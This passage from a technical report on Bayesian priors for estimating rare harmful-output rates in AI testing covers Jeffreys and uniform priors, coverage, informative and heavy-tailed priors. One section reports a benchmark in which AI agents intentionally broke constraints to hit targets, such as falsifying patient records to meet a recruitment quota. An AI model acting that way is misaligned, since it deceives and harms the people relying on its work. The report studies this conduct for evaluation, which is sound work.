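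Many Bayesians find it hard to accept that the Jeffreys prior depends on the stopping rule. For these plans, the probability of the observed outputs depends on θ in the same way whatever the stopping rule, so a prior that represents beliefs about the system should lead to the same posterior. The Jeffreys prior is instead computed from the Fisher information, which averages over results that the test could have produced but did not. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes the sampling rule as entering the Bayesian calculation through the prior. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) concludes that the Jeffreys prior does not express a real belief that some rates are more likely than others. Statisticians choose it for its mathematical properties, including how well its bounds perform over repeated tests, which depends on how the tests end.

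Unlike the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior depends on the sampling plan, so an analyst who names it has not fully specified a prior until she also states the plan.

### The argument over zero events

The statisticians Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen are the most persistent defenders of the uniform prior for clean tests. Their 2008 paper, *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, covers the case of zero events. According to Kerman's summary, they show by example that beta priors with either parameter below 1 can influence the posterior too much.

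When a is below 1, the prior density rises to infinity as the harm rate θ approaches zero. A test that finds no harmful outputs also favours rates near zero, so it reinforces the prior instead of correcting it. The Jeffreys prior gives a 2% probability to rates below 1 in 1,000, twenty times as much as the uniform prior. This extra weight has little effect on the estimate when the test finds many harmful outputs, but halves it when the test finds none.

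In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen also argue from agreement with standard practice. The rule of three comes from the Clopper–Pearson limit, a frequentist limit designed to cover the true rate at least 95% of the time. Among the common default priors they considered, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner give a Bayesian bound that agrees with it. For r harmful outputs among n, the uniform prior gives a Beta(r + 1, n − r + 1) posterior, while the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the 95% point of Beta(r + 1, n − r). The uniform bound from 1,000 outputs is therefore the Clopper–Pearson limit for the same number of harmful outputs in a test of 1,001.

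The same paper also corrects a common misuse of the rule. Three is an upper limit for the expected number of events in a second test of the same size, but the actual number can be higher. With the uniform prior, the chance of at most three events in the second test is only about 94%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for the actual count. After 1,000 clean outputs, this allows for up to four harmful ones in the next 1,000. Using the Jeffreys prior lowers this limit to two.

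Kerman replies that the uniform prior also carries information. After one harmful output in a large test, the uniform prior puts 74% of the posterior above the observed rate, compared with 57% for the Jeffreys prior. A larger sample with the same count does not reduce the uniform prior's figure. By this standard, the uniform prior influences the estimate more than the Jeffreys prior does, and it pushes the estimate upwards. But the comparison needs at least one harmful output, so it does not directly answer an argument about tests that found none.

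The drawback of the uniform prior is clearer in predictions far beyond the size of the test. After 1,000 clean outputs, the uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.1% that the next million will also be clean. The Jeffreys prior gives 3.2%, the neutral prior 10% and Beta(0.01, 0.01) 93%, but the data provide little support for any of the four figures.

Jeffreys did not consistently advocate the prior named after him. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, notes that Jeffreys proposed the uniform prior for outcomes with several categories, and argues that zero counts give no reason to depart from it. Jeffreys also thought that the uniform prior made it too hard to conclude that a whole population was of one type. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), he suggested setting aside some prior probability for the two extreme cases. Tuyl,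 Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, have since offered their own version of that proposal. Both proposals give positive probability to a true rate of exactly zero, which no Beta prior does.

### How often the bounds cover the true rate

An evaluator can compare the bounds by how often each would be right. Suppose the evaluator repeats the 1,000-output test many times on a system whose harm rate is known. A bound's coverage is the share of those tests in which it is at or above the true rate. A 95% posterior probability does not guarantee 95% coverage at every rate.

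| True rate | Uniform | Jeffreys | Neutral | Beta(0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 0.10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63.2% |
| 0.15% | 100% | 100% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 0.20% | 100% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.30% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.40% | 98.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Coverage jumps because the number of harmful outputs is a whole number, so only certain bounds are possible. The smallest Jeffreys bound is 0.192%, which comes from a clean test, meaning one with no harmful outputs. Every test therefore gives a high enough bound when the true rate is at or below 0.192%. Just above that rate, the bound from a clean test is too low, and 14.7% of tests are clean, so coverage drops to about 85%. It then climbs to 98% as clean tests become rarer, and falls again to about 90% once the true rate passes 0.390%, the bound after one harmful output.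 The uniform prior produces the same pattern, but its smallest bound is higher, and its coverage never falls more than a few hundredths of a percentage point below 95% at these rates.

Supporters of the Jeffreys prior can cite a theorem about one-sided bounds, explained by Berger and colleagues. In regular problems with one unknown, the Jeffreys prior is the only one for which the coverage error of these bounds shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Under other priors, it generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem assumes continuous data and a rate that stays fixed as the test grows. At a rate of 0.2%, a test of 1,000 outputs yields two harmful ones on average, which is too few for the theorem to help or for the jumps in coverage caused by discrete counts to shrink.

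The Jeffreys bound's coverage averages about 95.5% over all rates between 0 and 1%, weighted equally, while the uniform bound's averages about 98%. An analyst who wants bounds that are right about 95% of the time across many systems could reasonably prefer the Jeffreys prior, because the uniform bound is higher than that goal requires.

Coverage is also why some people defend a prior that depends on the sampling plan. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) compares tests of fixed length with tests that run until a fixed number of failures, and finds that coverage is much closer to its target when each plan uses its own Jeffreys prior. If a tester runs a system with a low harm rate until the first harmful output, the Jeffreys prior for that plan gives a bound with coverage very close to 95%, while the Jeffreys prior for a fixed-length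 test would give 98%.

For release decisions, where the Jeffreys bound fails matters more than its average coverage. At true rates between 0.192% and 0.390%, the bound is too low whenever a developer reports a clean test, meaning one with no harmful outputs, and only then. If a release rule requires at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, the Clopper–Pearson limit fully meets it and the uniform bound very nearly does. With either, however, the developer needs about 560 more clean outputs to reach the figure that the Jeffreys prior gives after 1,000.

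## Building a prior from earlier evidence

An informative prior replaces the defaults with what the analyst already knows, such as how an earlier version behaved, how similar systems behave or what experts expect. That knowledge can dominate the estimate when a test finds no harm. Because an analyst can then bias the estimate toward a preferred answer, other people need to be able to check each step in building the prior.

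### From evidence to a distribution

Building a prior from earlier evidence takes four steps: choose the evidence, state a mean and an upper percentile, fit a distribution to them, and check what data that distribution predicts. Winkler and colleagues illustrate the first three with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. An early report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one.

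Winkler and colleagues set the prior mean at 0.15%, based on the old agent's record. The mean is fairly easy to elicit because it is the probability that the next patient will react. For the upper percentile, they suppose that the analyst is 95% sure the risk is below 0.75%, five times the old agent's. They assumed this figure for the example and did not get it from a panel of radiologists.

They then fit a Beta distribution to that mean and 95% point, which gives Beta(0.042, 27.96), with a prior weight of 28. Adding 167 patients without a reaction gives Beta(0.042, 194.96). The posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. When they keep the prior mean at 0.15% and vary the weight from 1 to 5,000, the upper bound changes a good deal but never exceeds 0.4%.

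The fourth step shows a problem with this fit. Beta(0.042, 27.96) gives a 92% chance of no reactions among 167 patients, which is consistent with the early report. But it also gives a 78% chance of no reactions among 10,000 patients, where the old agent would cause about 15, and a median risk of roughly 1 in 700 million. An analyst who expects the new agent to be much like the old one would reject both of these last two figures.

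More than one prior fits the two stated judgements, a mean of 0.15% and a 95% point of 0.75%. Beta(0.224, 149.1) also fits them, but its median risk is about 1 in 5,000, and it gives a 39% chance of no reactions among 10,000 patients. After the same 167 patients, the upper bound under this prior is 0.35%, three times the published figure. Asking the analyst for a median would show which of the two priors fits better.

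Some judgements do not fit any Beta distribution. When the mean of a Beta distribution is small, its 95th percentile is at most about six times the mean. An analyst whose uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude therefore needs a different family, possibly one with heavier tails. Heavier tails also give more protection if the data conflict with the prior.

### Candour against caution

Medical experts did inform the prior in the other case that Winkler and colleagues describe, the newborn who tested positive for a genetic disorder. The probability that she had the disorder is

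prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000 and a sensitivity of 0.999. After consulting the experts, they chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate. The 13,000 earlier correct negatives turn it into Beta(1, 13,999), with a mean of 1 in 14,000, and the probability of disease comes to 5.3%. Using the rule-of-three limit of 3/13,000 instead gives 1.8% in their account, although the inputs they list produce 1.7%. Using the observed rate of zero makes the disorder certain.

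Most of the gap between 1.8% and 5.3% comes from using a mean instead of an upper bound. The posterior mean under a uniform prior would give 4.9%. The choice of prior still matters, since the Jeffreys prior would give 9.4%.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid rather than conservative, using all the available information in the prior and reporting the whole posterior. Setting an input deliberately high is cautious only if a higher value makes the final answer more cautious. In the newborn example, it lowered the estimated probability that the child had the disorder. Harm tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a judge catches every harmful output and flags 2% of all outputs, and its false-alarm rate is probably 1% but could be 2%. An evaluator who corrects for false alarms using the "cautious" 2% will conclude that the system produced no harm.

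The argument is weaker when a release rule only compares the harm rate with a limit, because it is then clear which direction is cautious. It also assumes that the person stating the prior wants to be candid.

Later in 2002, in *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply*, Browne and Eddings each proposed a way to report a clean result without a prior. Browne suggested 3/(n + 1.7) for investigators who reject priors, because the rule of three overstates the exact limit by 7.8% for 20 trials and by more than 20% for fewer than nine. His rule stays within about 1% of the exact value for three or more trials. For 1,000 outputs, the two rules differ by less than 0.2%. The reply points out an error in how Browne wrote the exact formula, which he had said few people know. It also argues that small samples require careful thought about the prior, and that statisticians should teach people to reason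 about such problems instead of giving them simple rules.

Eddings proposed support intervals, which contain every rate whose likelihood is at least 1/k of the maximum. After n clean outputs, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − k^(−1/n). For k = 8 and k = 32, the values he called typical, the upper end after 1,000 clean outputs is 0.21% and 0.35%, respectively. He also suggested publishing the whole likelihood function so readers could choose their own intervals. He agreed with Winkler and colleagues that decisions call for realistic priors.

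Winkler replied that reporting the likelihood is a good idea but leaves out the posterior probability, which most applications need. Readers could supply their own priors, but many would find that difficult. He therefore wanted experimenters to report the likelihood, commit to a prior, and show how other reasonable priors would change the posterior and the decision.

### Discounting earlier data

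Evidence about an earlier system often comes as counts. If the earlier system produced r₀ harmful outputs among n₀, the analyst can treat each one as a fraction δ of an output from the new system. Starting from a Beta(a, b) prior, this gives

Beta(a + δr₀, b + δ(n₀ − r₀))

Statisticians call this a power prior because it raises the likelihood of the earlier data to the power δ. A δ of 1 counts the old data in full and a δ of 0 discards them. The old data add δn₀ to the prior weight, so 100,000 earlier outputs with a δ of 0.1 count as 10,000.

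A lower prior weight can make the estimate less cautious. Suppose an earlier model produced 20 harmful outputs in 100,000, and the new model then produces none in 1,000. The table gives the new model's posterior mean under two priors, one using the discounted counts alone and the other adding them to a Jeffreys prior.

| Fraction of old data counted, δ | Weight of old data | Harmful per million, old data alone | Harmful per million, starting from Jeffreys |
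|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 198 | 203 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 182 | 227 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 350 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 18 | 472 |

If the prior is built from the earlier data alone, discounting that data more heavily makes the new model look safer. The discount reduces the count of earlier harmful outputs, so the new test, which found none, brings the estimate closer to zero. If the discounted data are added to a Jeffreys prior, heavier discounting instead moves the estimate towards about 500 per million, the result that prior gives without the earlier data. An analyst who discounts should therefore state which prior she started from, and should not present a low weight on the earlier data as a sign of caution.

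No formula determines δ. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses an assessor's stated beliefs to limit the influence of old data. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate per scenario is no higher in summer than in winter. She is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit these beliefs, so the paper calculates the lowest confidence that any of them allows in a summer rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

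After 200 clean summer scenarios, that confidence is 0.844 with no winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for about an eighth of a summer one. Further winter driving adds less and less, because doubt remains about whether summer is no worse. With a fixed δ, by contrast, enough old data would outweigh any new test. The result comes from one numerical example, and the method does not yet cover changes to the vehicle's own software.

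### When an earlier model informs a new one

Developers of language models can draw informative priors from the models they have already released. In one example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), two earlier versions of a model have been in safe use for over a year, the new version meets or exceeds their safety benchmarks, and the developer infers that the new version is also safe. A second example compares a new model with widely used competitors. According to the paper, such inferences depend on how well the tests represent and cover real conditions.

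*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which developers can often reuse task definitions, reference standards and scoring procedures from one model to the next, but need new evidence for claims about outputs when the model changes materially. They also need to reconsider whether the old evidence applies when the prompt is revised, a new type of request appears or the documents a system retrieves change. Even if models change too quickly for new tests to be practical, developers cannot assume that the old evidence still applies.

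In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) provide data on how well an older model's violation rate predicts a newer model's. They gave AI agents 40 simulated work tasks in which an honest agent might miss a performance target. In one task, an agent could meet a recruitment quota for a clinical trial only by falsifying patient records. They ran each task with two wordings and used a panel of language models to identify intentional violations. They tested nine pairs of older and newer models from the same product families on the same tasks.

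The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling error, and both were increases. Grok went from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. For the other seven pairs, the older model's rate was a reasonable guide to the newer model's, within the precision of about 80 runs. That precision is low enough that even Gemini Pro's fall from 55.6% to 43.8% was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

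A predictive check would have exposed the problem in the GPT family. Under the Jeffreys prior updated with the GPT-5.1 results, the chance of 17 or more violations in the next 80 runs is well under 1%, and GPT-5.5 had 17. An analyst who gave the GPT-5.1 runs full weight would have estimated GPT-5.5's violation rate at 14%. Giving them a tenth of that weight raises the estimate to 20%, close to the 22% from the GPT-5.5 runs with the Jeffreys prior alone. These figures treat the runs as independent, which overstates how much information they provide, because the runs use paired wordings of 40 tasks.

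Changes in prompts can matter even more than changes in the model. In two of the tasks, the agent had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then write a report. Across the models tested, the violation rate was 66.7% when the report was for a journal submission and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test that cannot estimate incident rates in deployment. Its violation rates are also far higher than those a developer would hope to demonstrate before release, and we don't know whether the rates of rare harms carry over from one model to the next better or worse than these do.

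New safeguards require a separate calculation. If the developer adds a filter that blocks 90% of harmful outputs, the prior mean should fall to a tenth of the old rate, provided the 90% figure holds for the kinds of harm the new model produces. Uncertainty about how well the filter works should widen the prior. An earlier rate is most informative when the prompts, settings, judge and safeguards stay the same and the model changes little. Running the old test prompts on the new model is a direct way to check whether the rate has changed.

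### Priors from experts, stakeholders and components

When no earlier counts apply, the analyst has to rely on judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists three possible sources of estimates: experts in the field, professional forecasters, and language models that simulate experts. Few people know both AI development and a particular area of risk, and their time is expensive. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, see an anonymous summary of the others' reasoning, and revise. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

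*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi process called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Participants answer questions in four steps designed to reduce overconfidence. They also do short calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. Overconfident participants can set an upper percentile too low, which makes a harm-rate prior too narrow.

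*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared nine human cybersecurity experts with simulated ones. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the humans, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed more. They also predicted a lower total risk and expressed less uncertainty. A prior built from their answers would therefore tend to be lower and narrower than one built from the human answers.

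*Scalable Delphi* compares simulated panels with three cybersecurity benchmarks whose results are known, and with human expert studies. The benchmark comparisons concern cyber capabilities, so they do not validate a prior for how often a model produces harmful output. The workshop participants considered recent findings of high correlation promising, but correlation alone does not make an estimate suitable as a prior. A panel whose estimates were always ten times too low would correlate perfectly with the truth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also cites work in which language models produced informative priors that were unreliable in certain respects.

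In *Embracing Ambiguity*, Long (2025) proposes priors for harm rates. A stakeholder states an expected rate and an interval, and the analyst solves for the Beta distribution that matches them. The rate and the interval's two endpoints set three conditions, but a Beta distribution has only two parameters, so an exact solution usually does not exist. If the stakeholder gives only a mean and a rough width, the method uses a default rule to set the prior weight, for example to 2 or 5.

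That rule works badly for rare harm. Suppose a stakeholder expects 1 harmful output in 10,000 and the analyst assigns a weight of 2. After 1,000 clean outputs, the posterior mean is 1 in 5 million, 500 times lower than the stakeholder's figure. In the experiments, Long simulates stakeholders with settings based on public datasets of human ratings, and leaves studies with real people to future work.

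In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) build priors from a system's components, assigning separate starting beliefs to the risks from its datasets, hardware and model. They base these beliefs on characteristics such as robustness, interpretability and available computing power. The framework then updates the beliefs using observations of the system in use. Its priors describe hidden risk states on an abstract scale, so an analyst would need a further model to turn them into a harmful-output rate. Banerjee and Raju have not tested the framework experimentally, and the numbers in their worked example are illustrative. They call constructing informative priors for complex systems an open problem.

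### When the developer supplies the prior

A developer usually has the best evidence for a prior, including usage logs, unpublished tests and records of what changed between versions. It also benefits from a low estimate if it wants to release the system. A critic who wants to delay release benefits from a high one, and an outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access or future work. Each can influence the result without inventing evidence, because several choices at each step are defensible. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, for example, the older models' violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 55.6%, so an analyst who decides which systems count as similar can choose from a wide range of prior means.

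Expressing a prior as a number of observations makes some of these choices easier to challenge. Suppose a developer wants to report an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 after only 1,000 clean outputs. With *a* set to 1, the bound is approximately 3/(1,000 + *b*), so *b* must be about 29,000. The developer is claiming knowledge equivalent to about 29,000 earlier harmless outputs, and a reviewer can ask to see those outputs and judge how relevant they are.

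However, a prior with a small weight can be just as strong. Beta(0.027, 1) has a weight of about 1 and gives a bound just under 1 in 10,000 after the same test, because its very small *a* puts most of the prior probability close to zero. A reviewer should therefore check the prior's median and the predicted number of harmful outputs in a large sample, as well as the weight.

When outside experts help set the prior, the choice depends partly on whoever selects the panel. A developer can easily rerun a simulated panel with different instructions until it gives a convenient answer. But simulated panels are easier to audit than human panels if the developer records the model version, the instructions and every run.

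Winkler's advice to state a prior and show alternatives helps readers see how much the estimate depends on the prior, but the developer may also choose the alternatives. Readers can rely less on the developer's choices if it publishes how many outputs it tested and how many were harmful. Under the binomial model, anyone with those two counts can recalculate the estimate with a different prior.

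## Heavy-tailed priors and conflict with the data

A prior built from earlier evidence can be wrong about a new system. Suppose an earlier model produced about 1 harmful output in 10,000, and an analyst gives its successor a Beta(1, 9999) prior, which has that mean and a weight of 10,000. She then tests 1,000 outputs and finds 10 harmful ones. The observed rate is 1%, a hundred times the prior mean, but the posterior is Beta(11, 10989), with a mean of 0.1% and an upper bound of 0.15%. Under this posterior, a second test of the same size has only about a 1.3 in a million chance of finding 10 or more harmful outputs, as the first test did.

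Statisticians call this a prior-data conflict. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) points out that a Beta update averages the prior and the data, so the posterior doesn't show that the two disagreed. A predictive check does reveal the conflict. Under the Beta(1, 9999) prior, the probability of 10 or more harmful outputs in 1,000 was about 4 in 100 billion.

*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) relates this kind of check to how sensitive the result is to the prior. In one of its examples with a Beta prior, the check gave 0.71, which indicates no conflict, and switching to another prior could make the data at most 1.4 times more probable. In another, the check gave 0.0000062, and switching could make the data about 46,000 times more probable. When that factor is so large, moving even a little probability to a different prior can change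 the answer completely, an effect people use deliberately when they choose heavy-tailed priors.

### Moving a tenth of the prior

The simplest heavy-tailed prior for a rate is a mixture. The analyst keeps 90% of her probability on Beta(1, 9999) and moves 10% to the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), in case the earlier model is a poor guide. Each component updates in the usual way, and Bayes' theorem also updates the weights. It multiplies each weight by the component's marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the component gave to the observed count before the test:

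C(n, r) · B(a + r, b + n − r) / B(a, b)

The probability of seeing 10 harmful outputs in 1,000 is 1/1,001 under the uniform prior and 3.4 in 100 billion under Beta(1, 9999), a ratio of about 30 million to one. The uniform component therefore goes from 10% of the weight to more than 99.9999%, and the posterior mean is 1.1%. If the uniform component had started with only a millionth of the weight, the posterior mean would have been 1.07%.

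| Harmful outputs in 1,000 | Mean under Beta(1, 9999) | Final weight on the uniform component | Mean under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| 1 | 0.018% | 0.1% | 0.018% |
| 2 | 0.027% | 1.5% | 0.031% |
| 3 | 0.036% | 14% | 0.087% |
| 4 | 0.045% | 64% | 0.34% |
| 5 | 0.055% | 95% | 0.57% |
| 10 | 0.10% | over 99.9999% | 1.1% |

With up to two harmful outputs, the mixture gives nearly the same answer as the original prior. In *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, Gagnon (2021) asks for this property: a heavy-tailed prior should give similar results to the light-tailed prior it replaces when the prior and the data don't conflict. With five or more harmful outputs, the mixture's estimate is close to the observed rate.

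Between these extremes, the estimate depends heavily on the initial weights. With four harmful outputs, the posterior mean is 0.11% if the uniform component starts with 1% of the probability and 0.47% if it starts with 50%. The posterior then has two peaks, near 0.04% and 0.4%, and the mean of 0.34% under the original mixture lies between them. An analyst who gets such a result should report both peaks, because the mean alone does not show that it is still unclear after the test whether the earlier model is a good guide.

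Medical statisticians use mixtures of this kind to borrow information from past trials. The control group in a new trial often receives a treatment already tested in earlier trials, so its results are partly predictable. A meta-analytic-predictive prior combines the earlier control groups, allows for differences between trials, and predicts the rate in the next one. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) developed a robust version in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*. This version adds a weakly informative or vague component to the mixture, as described in a Novartis guide, *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*. Jesse (2026), in *Bayesian Information Borrowing*, applies the method to trials that follow patients over time. He writes that borrowing can make the new trial smaller but risks bias and more false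 positives.

The vague component needs to be chosen as carefully as its weight. A uniform prior may suit a treatment that helps a third of patients, but for a harm rate it puts 99% of its probability above 1%. It therefore predicts low counts badly and dominates the posterior only at higher counts. If the analyst instead uses Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, three harmful outputs in 1,000 give that component 92% of the weight, compared with 14% for the uniform component, and the posterior mean is 0.34% instead of 0.087%. Someone who wants a low estimate could therefore choose the vaguer component and justify it as the more modest assumption.

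### How hard each prior pulls

A heavy-tailed prior can also be a single smooth curve, which analysts usually place on the log-odds scale, η = log(θ/(1 − θ)). On this scale a rate of 1 in 100 is −4.6, 1 in 10,000 is −9.2 and 1 in a million is −13.8. For rare harm, each tenfold change in the rate is a step of about 2.3. An analyst who is unsure of the order of magnitude can state a centre and a scale (a typical distance from the centre) and then choose a shape. The three usual shapes are the normal distribution, which has the lightest tails, the Student-t, whose degrees of freedom control how heavy its tails are, and the Cauchy, which is the Student-t with one degree of freedom.

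The shapes differ in how strongly they resist the data. The binomial log-likelihood, written in terms of η, is rη − n log(1 + e^η), and its slope is r − nθ. At the peak of the posterior on this scale, that slope must balance the slope of the log prior:

r − nθ = pull of the prior at η

The pull is therefore measured in harmful outputs. If the test finds 10 and the prior exerts a downward pull of 4, the estimate settles near the rate that would produce 6. For a prior with scale s, the pull at distance d from its centre is d/s² if the prior is normal and 2d/(s² + d²) if it is Cauchy. The normal pull grows without limit as d increases, while the Cauchy pull peaks at 1/s when d = s and then shrinks.

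At a harmful-output rate of θ, a Beta(a, b) prior has a pull of (a + b)θ − a. At a rate of 1%, Beta(1, 9999) has a pull of 99 harmful outputs, compared with the 10 observed in the test. The table shows results for the same test when priors centred on 1 in 10,000 replace Beta(1, 9999).

| Prior on the log-odds | Pull at the estimate, scale 1 | Posterior mean, scale 1 | Pull at the estimate, scale 0.5 | Posterior mean, scale 0.5 |
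|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.1 | 0.60% | 9.0 | 0.10% |
| Student-t, 7 degrees of freedom | 1.3 | 0.87% | 1.7 | 0.83% |
| Cauchy | 0.4 | 0.96% | 0.4 | 0.96% |

Halving the scale cuts the estimate to a sixth with a normal prior but hardly changes it with a Cauchy prior. An overconfident analyst who sets the scale too small would therefore distort the estimate badly with a normal prior but very little with a Cauchy prior, provided the test finds enough harmful outputs.

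A double-exponential prior resists conflicting data less than a normal prior does and more than a Cauchy prior does. Its pull stays at 1/s however far away the data are, so its influence is limited but never disappears.

### Why the data win

Gagnon traces the idea of using heavy tails to resolve conflicts to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, and the formal theory to Dawid (1973), Hill (1974) and O'Hagan (1979). The simplest case has one observation, equal to an unknown quantity plus an error. If the prior's tails fall off more slowly than the error's, the prior's influence vanishes as the observation moves away from the prior's centre. If the error has the heavier tails, the observation loses its influence instead.

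The argument depends on how much the prior density varies over the values the data leave plausible. Ten harmful outputs in 1,000 put the log-odds at about −4.6, give or take 0.3. Across that range, the density of a Cauchy prior centred on 1 in 10,000 with scale 1 changes by a factor of only about 1.3, so it almost cancels when the posterior is normalised. The density of a normal prior with the same centre and scale changes by a factor of about 19, in favour of the lower rate. As the observed rate moves further above the prior's centre, the Cauchy factor approaches 1 while the normal factor keeps growing.

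In *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with applications to Binary Clinical Trials*, Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi prove a version of this result that covers harm counts, even though a harm count is not an observation with an error added. Their theorem applies to priors whose tails fall off like a power of η, such as the Cauchy and the Student-t, and to likelihoods that fall off fast enough. A binomial likelihood does so on both sides if the test contains at least one harmful and one harmless output. In *Heavy tailed priors* (2011), a simulation holds the observed rate at 50% and moves a Cauchy prior steadily away from it. As the conflict grows, the estimate returns to the observed rate, but the posterior variance does not consistently rise or fall.

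These theorems describe what happens as a conflict becomes extreme. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of such theorems and conclude that they do not come close to covering models as complex as those in routine use. They also note that the less favoured source of information may lose only part of its influence. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) gives a simpler proof for regression with heavy-tailed errors. Because the heavy tails are in the data model, the analysis discards outlying observations rather than the prior.

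Putting the heavy tails in the prior assumes that the data can be trusted. Gagnon states this assumption, but it often fails in harm testing because judges flag harmless outputs. Under the mixture prior, ten such false alarms in 1,000 harmless outputs would raise the estimate from 0.009% to 1.1%. A conflict is therefore a reason to have people read the flagged outputs before accepting the new estimate.

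### When the test finds no harm

Now suppose that all 1,000 outputs are harmless. The likelihood is then nearly flat at rates far below 1/n, so the posterior keeps nearly the same shape as the prior there. The theorem of Fúquene and colleagues no longer protects the estimate, because the likelihood does not fall as the rate approaches zero.

Comparing the slopes leads to the same conclusion. With r = 0, the data pull the estimate down with a strength of nθ, which is 0.01 harmful outputs at a rate of 1 in 100,000. A Cauchy prior's pull of 0.4 was trivial against 10 harmful outputs, but here it is forty times as strong as the pull of the data.

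Heavy tails can even make the result less cautious. A Cauchy prior centred on a rate of 1%, with scale 1, gives a 3.4% probability to rates below one in a million. If a test of 1,000 outputs finds no harmful ones, it rules out most of the higher rates, and that probability rises to 28%. The 28% comes from the Cauchy prior's heavy lower tail, since a normal prior with the same centre and scale gives such rates almost no probability before or after the test. The mixture of Beta(1, 9999) and a uniform prior has a heavy tail only towards higher rates. After the same test, it gives about a 1% probability to rates below one in a million, so it is a safer way to guard against an optimistic prior.

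A Cauchy prior on the log-odds η also leaves η with no finite posterior mean after a test with no harmful outputs. In the lower tail, the prior density falls like 1/η² and the likelihood is close to 1, so η times the posterior density behaves like 1/η, and its integral diverges. The posterior mean of the rate θ still exists because θ always lies between 0 and 1, and so do the median and the 95% upper bound.

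Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) prove the general result in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*. Logistic regression models the log-odds as a constant plus the sum of each predictor multiplied by its coefficient. Separation occurs when a combination of predictors sorts the outcomes perfectly, or perfectly except for ties. Ghosh and colleagues call a predictor a solitary separator if its sign alone is enough to do this. They show that under independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a coefficient exists only if its predictor is not a solitary separator.

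In a clean test, the constant term meets this definition because a negative constant alone fits every outcome. Centring the other predictors can remove the problem from their coefficients, but it does not change the constant term. The theorem assumes at least one predictor besides the constant, while the integral above covers a single rate.

Software will print a posterior average even when the posterior mean is not finite. In a simulation with 30 observations and a solitary separator, Ghosh and colleagues drew a million samples from the posterior, and the running average of the affected coefficient kept diverging under the Cauchy prior. The average settled quickly under normal and Student-t priors, the latter with 7 degrees of freedom. Any Student-t prior with more than one degree of freedom guarantees a finite mean. An analyst who keeps the Cauchy prior should convert each sample to a rate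 before averaging.

### The Cauchy default and its evidence

Ghosh and colleagues were testing a proposal from Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. Gelman and colleagues put the predictors on a common scale and gave each coefficient a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5, because a predictor rarely shifts the log-odds by more than 5. They based the scale on a single trial with half a success and half a failure. This is the Jeffreys prior on the log-odds scale, and it closely resembles a Student-t curve with 7 degrees of freedom and scale 2.5. They chose the Cauchy to allow for an occasional very large coefficient.

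The constant term matters most for a harm rate. Gelman and colleagues observed that a scale of 2.5 would put the rate probably between 1% and 99%, which might not make sense for rare conditions, so they used a scale of 10. They describe this as expecting a rate between 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻⁹. After 1,000 clean outputs, this prior gives an upper bound of 0.04%, about a fifth of the Jeffreys bound. It also puts 48% of the posterior below 10⁻⁹, a figure that no test of 1,000 outputs could support.

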